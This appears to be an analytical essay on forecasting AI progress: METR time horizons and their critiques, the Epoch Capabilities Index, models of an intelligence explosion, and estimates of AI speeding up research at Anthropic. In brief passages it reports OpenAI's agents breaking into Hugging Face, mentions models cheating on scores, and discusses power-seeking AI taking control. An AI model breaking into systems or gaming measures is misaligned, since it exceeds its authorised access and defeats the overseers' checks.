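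METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

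The calculation uses the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, then

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β,

where β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. This is the same as fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen.

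Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon is taken as 16 hours, the odds of success rise from 1 to 1 on 16-hour tasks to 4 to 1 on 3-hour tasks. Assuming the odds grow by a constant factor each time the task length halves, that factor is about 1.8. A 99% chance of success, or odds of 99 to 1, would then take about eight halvings, which puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes.

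| Chance of success | Odds | Longest task, if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 3 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 4 minutes |

So the same model could seem close to replacing a software engineer or barely able to handle an errand, depending on how often it has to succeed. A mathematician who can check proofs automatically may accept one success in a hundred attempts, while a bank that lets an agent move money would want a success rate far above 99%. In January, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

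### Why the figures for Mythos Preview are uncertain

The 16-hour figure is best read as a lower bound. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and Mythos Preview could do most of METR's tasks.

METR also knows least about the longest tasks. The suite described in its *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Because the estimates for the others contain random errors, the tasks that look longest will tend to be those whose length someone overestimated. In March METR (2026) calculated, very tentatively, that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%. Better timings might therefore have lowered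 Mythos Preview's figure, although a longer suite might have raised it.

The four-minute figure is much less reliable because it is extrapolated from a curve that METR fitted mainly to find the 50% point. METR tried several other reasonable curves, and for some recent models these gave 80% horizons up to twice as long. If the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview were 6 hours instead of 3, the same calculation would give a 99% horizon of 37 minutes.

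Another of METR's checks shows that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Unexpected failures on short tasks make it slope more gently, and a gentler slope crosses 50% at a longer task.

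METR says that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. Almost all of them would have to be free of faults, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. METR also mentions research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, so even a careful person's 99% horizon might not be much longer than the one the table gives for Mythos Preview.

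It is unclear what the "80%" in an 80% horizon should refer to. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates the chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length from the chance of solving a random task of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because some tasks of any given length are much more difficult than others, and using it can make an 80% horizon about ten times shorter.

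### Nguyen and Fithian's statistical critique

In October Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether an hour of human work means the same thing at every point on METR's scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it, but they let the data determine the shape of that relationship.

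Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve relating a task's length to its difficulty for AI is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose again. An AI whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains look equally large on METR's chart. On tasks left out of the fitting, their curve predicted success better than METR's type of curve on all 12 of their measures.

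The correction mostly affects older models, which had horizons of a few minutes. But it also undermines the four-minute figure for Mythos Preview, because the calculated horizons for 95% and 99% success (27 and 4 minutes) both lie within the flat stretch. If tasks of these two lengths are about equally hard for AI, the model should succeed at both about equally often, and it makes little sense to ask for the exact length at which it reaches 99%.

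Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI has improved at software tasks, even where its hours are misleading. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changed the rate of doubling by less than 10%, but plausible systematic errors could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

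### Why METR's tests are running out

METR has had trouble building tasks as fast as AI learns to do them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, when the record was about five. A few weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She did not treat the 12-hour estimate as precise, since METR's range of uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But she pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

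Good long tasks are hard to make because somebody has to design each one, write a program to grade it and find experts willing to spend days on it while METR times them. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed longer ones.

More money would not solve every problem in testing AI. Companies can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so a test has to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises to avoid overstating what AI can do. METR has far fewer resources than the companies to build such tests. Human projects that last for months also usually involve other people. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could work for three years without help, or only with the regular feedback that a manager gives an employee. None of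 METR's tasks at the time involved a back-and-forth with a person, so it could not tell from its data.

The November update added much longer tasks as well as the exercises in judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures agree well with the earlier ones, since 16 hours in April would grow at that rate to about 42 hours in September, when Astra came out. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the 16-hour figure was uncertain and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

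### Horizons on real work

Horizons look much shorter in data from inside AI companies. In November OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on those in METR's original suite, and Google has also released some figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared both with a projection of METR's trend, which gives the best AI an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, so the companies' estimates are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

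AI systems' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete as measured by how long the tasks take people, vary widely between types of work. METR found in 2025 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Its standard tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, whereas a request at work may depend on a conversation from last week. METR's human testers lacked such background knowledge too, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

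Still, Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. He did not have METR measurements for those models and estimated their horizons from other benchmark scores, a conversion that magnifies small errors. Some of the tasks employees give an AI may also be impossible as described. If a fifth were, even a perfect system could not score above 80%. Many of the shortest forecasts are based on Anthropic's apparent acceleration, but Anthropic has not published comparable data.

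These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. Epoch, METR and OpenAI have each found that models do worse on open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, told MIT Technology Review that METR's results did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids some of these difficulties by not using human time as its measure. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose model A has scores on an algebra test and a coding test, and model B has scores on the same coding test and a law test. The shared coding test lets Epoch place both models and all three tests on one scale. When models saturate an old benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one to the same scale.

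When Lee analysed GPT-6 Astra's results in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the model led the index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, with 162. These broad averages conceal uneven abilities. Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics, but on the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

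By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra, scoring 174 to Astra's 169 according to Epoch's newsletter. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead represented roughly four months of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Both of these leading models failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees.

The index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, and both trends can be right. In METR's formula, adding a fixed amount to a model's ability multiplies its time horizon by a fixed factor, so steady growth in ability produces exponential growth in the horizon. Because ability has no natural unit, neither curve is the true shape of progress.

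The ECI is seriously limited as a measure of the distance to superintelligence because it ranks models against one another, and no score on it marks the level of the best humans or of a system far beyond them. A model could gain 50 points from harder mathematics and coding benchmarks without getting better at choosing a research question. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can combine so many benchmarks only because it does not tie the result to anything outside them, which also makes the result harder to interpret.

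### What "far" can mean when abilities are uneven

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz reports. The phrase suits a model that can solve open problems in physics but cannot do a research organisation's routine tasks to its satisfaction. Superintelligence is defined as a large lead over the best humans at virtually everything, so such a model's weakest abilities are a better guide to how far away it is than its strongest. Judging by the strongest alone could make superintelligence seem almost here. At designing AI evaluations, present models have only just come near the standard of competent professionals, which is far below the level the definition requires.

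A large gap in ability can close quickly. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months. Progress could be slower on tasks whose answers cannot be graded automatically. The improvement in METR's exercise on designing evaluations suggests that progress on such tasks has not stopped, but a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is too vague to extrapolate.

AI could be dangerous before it is superintelligent, since Carlsmith's calculation requires it to excel only at some tasks that confer power. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July with abilities well short of superintelligence. But keeping control of a society would take years of sound judgement in unfamiliar situations. An AI that mistakes its own setup errors for discoveries, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch, would probably be bad at that.

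## Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI does research faster. Few people doubt that some form of this loop exists, but experts disagree about whether each improvement will come sooner than the last. The loop could slow because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for computers to run experiments.

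### The mathematics of the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of computers and AI does all of its research. Let *A* be the level of its software, measured by how much useful work its AI can do on those computers. Let *R* be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. A standard economic model assumes that

*A* = *R*^*r*,

where *r* measures how well research pays off. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the level of the software. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the level by only 41%.

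To double *A*, the company has to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But each doubling also gives the company twice as much AI labour, because it can run twice as many copies on the same computers, and twice the labour does the work in half the time. So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, and progress keeps accelerating. With *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research and never stops improving. The dividing line is *r* = 1.

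This version assumes that research needs only labour. Suppose instead that it also needs experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas, and that the two count equally, each with an exponent of 0.5. If compute is fixed, doubling the labour produces only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.5) times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2, which produced runaway progress in the labour-only version, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2.

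The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better.

| *r* | Experimental compute | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No limit on research | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1.2 | No limit on research | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.2 | Fixed, counts for half | 1.26 | 4 years | 17 years |
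| 1.9 | No limit on research | 0.72 | 10 days | 21 months |
| 1.9 | Fixed, counts for half | 1.02 | 7 months | 5 years |

If *r* is only a little above 1, progress accelerates slowly at first. A dramatic explosion would need a higher *r* or a very short first doubling, which full automation could produce by making research much faster straight away. If *r* were below 1, a company could get a large one-off boost from automation and then slow down.

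### Estimates of how well research pays off

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. For example, if the total effort in a field doubled while its algorithms became 2.3 times as efficient, *r* would be about 1.2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used this kind of evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concluded that the feedback from automating research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly speed up progress.

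More recent estimates also tend to be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but it cautions that this evidence comes from limited data and simplified models. In September it judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

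These values are also a problematic basis for predicting an automated future because AI companies have in the past hired researchers and bought computers at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. An *r* of 1.2 for the two together would not show that extra labour alone could produce runaway progress, which is why the third row of the table matters so much.

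Software efficiency can't keep doubling forever either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, accounts for this limit, the initial speed-up from automation, the value of *r* and the shrinking benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means what companies have recently achieved in a year with better software and more computers combined, so matching it with software alone would be hard. Their most likely outcome is a burst of a few years' progress, which may not be enough to produce superintelligence.

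The simple model also assumes that better software only adds more copies of the same researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates greater efficiency, which gets more research out of each computer, from greater capability, which lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. It assumes that research tasks depend on one another. If a few people still had to choose every experiment, making models cheap enough to run a thousand AI programmers would not speed up research very much. An AI that could choose experiments would remove that bottleneck.

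### Whether labour can replace computing power

Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully or writing faster code, but how far this can go is an open question. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is well above 1, a company with enough AI researchers could keep making progress with few computers. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits how fast research can go. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even an infinite supply of researchers using the same computers could only double the rate of research.

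Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used two models and got opposite results. In the first, labour and computing power were substitutes. In the second, they were complements, meaning that each was of limited use without the other. The second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, which increases the computing power needed for a realistic experiment.

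Which of these models is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a technique that helps a small AI model nearly always helps a huge one, a company can test thousands of ideas cheaply. But if some techniques only work, or only fail, at full size, the company has to keep running expensive tests at that size. Data from four companies are not enough to settle this, especially since AI did little of their research during most of the period.

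*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several possible bottlenecks besides computing power for experiments, including computing power to run AI researchers, computing power to train new models, human labour and data. A company with a fixed stock of computers has to divide it among running AI researchers, training models and conducting experiments, so every extra copy of an AI researcher leaves less capacity for the other uses. Such shortages would not necessarily stop progress, but they make the more optimistic rows of the table harder to believe.

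### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI research is already speeding itself up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

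Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They based this estimate on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

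*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

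Evidence from unreleased models made it more plausible that the trend had really changed. Including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR did not test them itself, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The public models alone could still fit that explanation.

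METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. But the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

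One researcher also said in the interviews that programming an idea had once taken a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. With AI, they were testing many more ideas. AI could not yet, without people, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore still some way from the simple model, in which AI does all the research.

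METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust.

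METR disclosed possible sources of bias in its own position. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR could also lose future access to AI companies if it criticised redactions. But METR kept control of its conclusions, and Anthropic had no obvious interest in an outside group announcing that the company's research was accelerating while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note, however, that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well see faster progress as good news.

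Anthropic's estimates were already close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

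METR's figure is a credible rough estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models have improved on gradable tasks. It is weaker evidence about why they improved at that pace, and weaker still about whether AI research can keep accelerating. One year of faster progress is not enough to determine *r*, because a one-off boost from better coding tools could look the same over that period as the start of an explosion.

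### Cotra's inference to a tenfold speed-up in labour

Ajeya Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Since training compute did not grow faster than usual, software had to improve more than twice as fast for the total rate to double. If software normally supplies two thirds of progress, it had to improve 2.5 times as fast, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If it supplies half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about METR's estimates.
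2. Better software requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows at its usual rate, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the necessary uplift may have reached about 10.

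Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because people in a team have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up the company's research this much. But the researchers in the time warp would still have to wait for their experiments, which would seem to them to take ten times as long.

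The first two steps resemble a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed earlier in 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.) He took the speed of software research to be

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45,

and assumed that software supplies about two thirds of AI progress. A fourfold speed-up of labour would then make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress would take a speed-up of about 5.3. He was writing about Mythos Preview, after Anthropic had reported a productivity uplift of four from a staff survey. His own guess was 1.55, and he thought that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

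Greenblatt also considered exponents for labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. To double AI progress, labour would have to go 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times as fast with 0.3. The choice of exponent therefore matters at least as much as Cotra's third step. Cotra calls her figure of 10 very uncertain, and it is best to treat it as one value in a wide range.

She also points out that the calculated figure agrees surprisingly well with the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 12. The agreement is weak evidence, because the calculated figure could easily have been 4 or 20, and METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

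If the calculation is roughly right, AI research could speed up quickly, because researchers who already get ten times as much done would soon have even better AI to help them. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But according to her third step, progress slows unless the uplift keeps rising. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r* and on computing power, and METR's public evidence does not settle either one.

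### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli's most important objection is to Cotra's second step. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its past trend would predict, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, with no extra help from AI. The labour speed-up needed to double AI progress would then fall from 5.3 times to 3 times.

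Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did increase its experimental compute in this way. When researchers can program a test in an hour instead of two days, they have more tests to run, so it makes sense to give them more computers. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that allowing for this increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's 80%. He sees this result as a reason to favour regulations that limit computing power for research.

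Tadepalli is arguing from incentives and has no figures showing how Anthropic divided up its computers. Other demands on them, such as training runs and paying customers, could have prevented a large increase in computing for experiments. One could also reply that if better AI led the company to run more experiments, AI was still the underlying cause. But the feedback loop also depends on computers, which software cannot copy as it can copy AI researchers. A company that speeds up by moving machines from other work to experiments will eventually have none left to move. Tadepalli's objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that the acceleration will continue than to doubt that it happened.

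His second objection is that the reported uplifts have implausible consequences. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute, or fire 98% of its researchers, than go without its best models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements. The compute figure follows directly from Greenblatt's formula, in which cutting compute to 9% slows research about as much as making researchers work at a seventh of their speed. The staff figure is less certain because it also requires an assumption about how much a large team achieves compared with a small one, and because it involves a fifty-fold change, while Greenblatt trusted his formula only for changes of less than about thirty-fold.

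Tadepalli's much lower uplift of 1.3 comes from OpenAI's staff survey, which asked researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the best AI. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, losing that much would slow research by about 15%, the same as slowing labour by a factor of 1.3. An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall AI progress by only about 10%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger.

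The wording of a survey question can easily change the answer. Tadepalli suggests that people who call themselves 12 times as productive might hesitate to say that they are 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, but he does not believe that AI makes all his work five times as fast. People who answer a quick poll with an emoji may well be thinking of their best week.

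OpenAI's question also has a weakness, because few people have experience of giving up colleagues in exchange for software. But to say what they would sacrifice, people have to consider all of their work, including meetings and waiting for results, so the question probably deserves more weight than the polls.

Tadepalli's third argument is that Google DeepMind has caught up. If a company's progress depended mainly on its internal AI, the companies with the best models should have pulled further ahead. Yet DeepMind's latest Gemini models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and its reported results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. This evidence is indirect, since DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders realised. It may also have caught up by using Google's vast computing resources, which would support Tadepalli's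 view that computing power still matters a great deal.

### What uplift studies have found

METR's earlier trials show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI was making them about 20% faster.

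A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February the estimates had changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included a possible slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers who relied most on AI no longer wanted to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers found it hard to report their hours when they did other work while an agent ran.

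These trials are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of uplift, because they used far weaker AI than today's. Their lesson about self-reports still applies. In May 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size and question framing, among other problems.

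Counting output can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. People use AI to do things they would not have bothered to do by hand. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a polished chart viewer that would have taken a day by hand, the uplift on that task is enormous, but the researcher may have gained only a slightly nicer way to look at the data. METR therefore distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work.

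METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, avoids several of these difficulties. Every participant had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, with eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to avoid the study for fear of working without it. The fixed task also prevented participants from choosing work that suited the AI.

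The figure of 1.8 measures one model's advantage over another, so the uplift compared with having no AI could be much larger. The task also suited AI well, because a script's speed is easy to measure and the participants did not have to decide what was worth researching. METR's researchers presented the work as an unpolished note that need not reflect the organisation's views. Repeating the pilot with each new generation of models could show whether the improvements are getting larger or smaller. But to test the feedback loop, METR would also need tasks in which researchers choose their own experiments and share a limited supply of computers.

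## Whether skill at AI research would carry over to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could be better than any person at improving AI software and still be a mediocre lawyer, diplomat or biologist. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would match the best people in all three jobs. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply that getting from SAR to TED-AI could easily take only months.

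METR's report on Anthropic does not address this step, which Tadepalli considers the main crux in disagreements about superintelligence. He objects that the project's model treats a TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any sign that AI research is accelerating also counts as a sign that superintelligence is near. He finds it plausible that tasks without a clear standard of success would hold AI back, but says he has not thought about it enough to take a side.

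### Why the step could be short

A better way of learning would shorten the step most. Kokotajlo expects automated research to end AI's need for so much data, and he told Patel that the resulting systems would learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Companies could then teach them new jobs much as they teach new employees. Unlike an employee, a system could also be copied, and 1,000 copies that each spent a week in a different law firm would gather about 19 years of experience between them. Developers would still have to find a reliable way to combine what the copies had learned, but a SAR would be well suited to that problem.

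General methods have also spread from one field to another. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it to improve machine translation, but it also proved very good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many fields. In the transformer's case, however, only the method spread, because a network trained to translate could not generate images without being trained on them.

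So the argument also depends on where the data for each new field would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to produce synthetic data (artificial training examples). Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law, so an automated researcher presumably could too. However, the study could not cover the private data that companies commission from experts, and filtering can only select from what somebody has already recorded.

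Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objects that somebody first has to define what counts as progress. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can improve without cheating. Patel answers that researchers already have general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. This measures broad knowledge well, but a model could become excellent at predicting legal documents without becoming much better at winning cases.

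Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. He quotes Toby Ord's observation that AI is starting to automate proof but that there is very little evidence it can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these abilities matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which recipes produce better models and do not need theory for its own sake. If he is right, a SAR is easier to build, but going from a SAR to a system that excels in other fields is harder, because the SAR could still lack an ability that the best experts in many of those fields depend on.

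### Whether training on checkable tasks improves other skills

Developers do most of their reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so how far skill at AI research would carry over to other work depends partly on how much this training improves other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, but those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

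Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found a limit to this carry-over in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), using reinforcement learning in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on something else, but they needed training on logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables to improve much at those tasks. Cheng and colleagues linked the difference to pre-training data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three areas.

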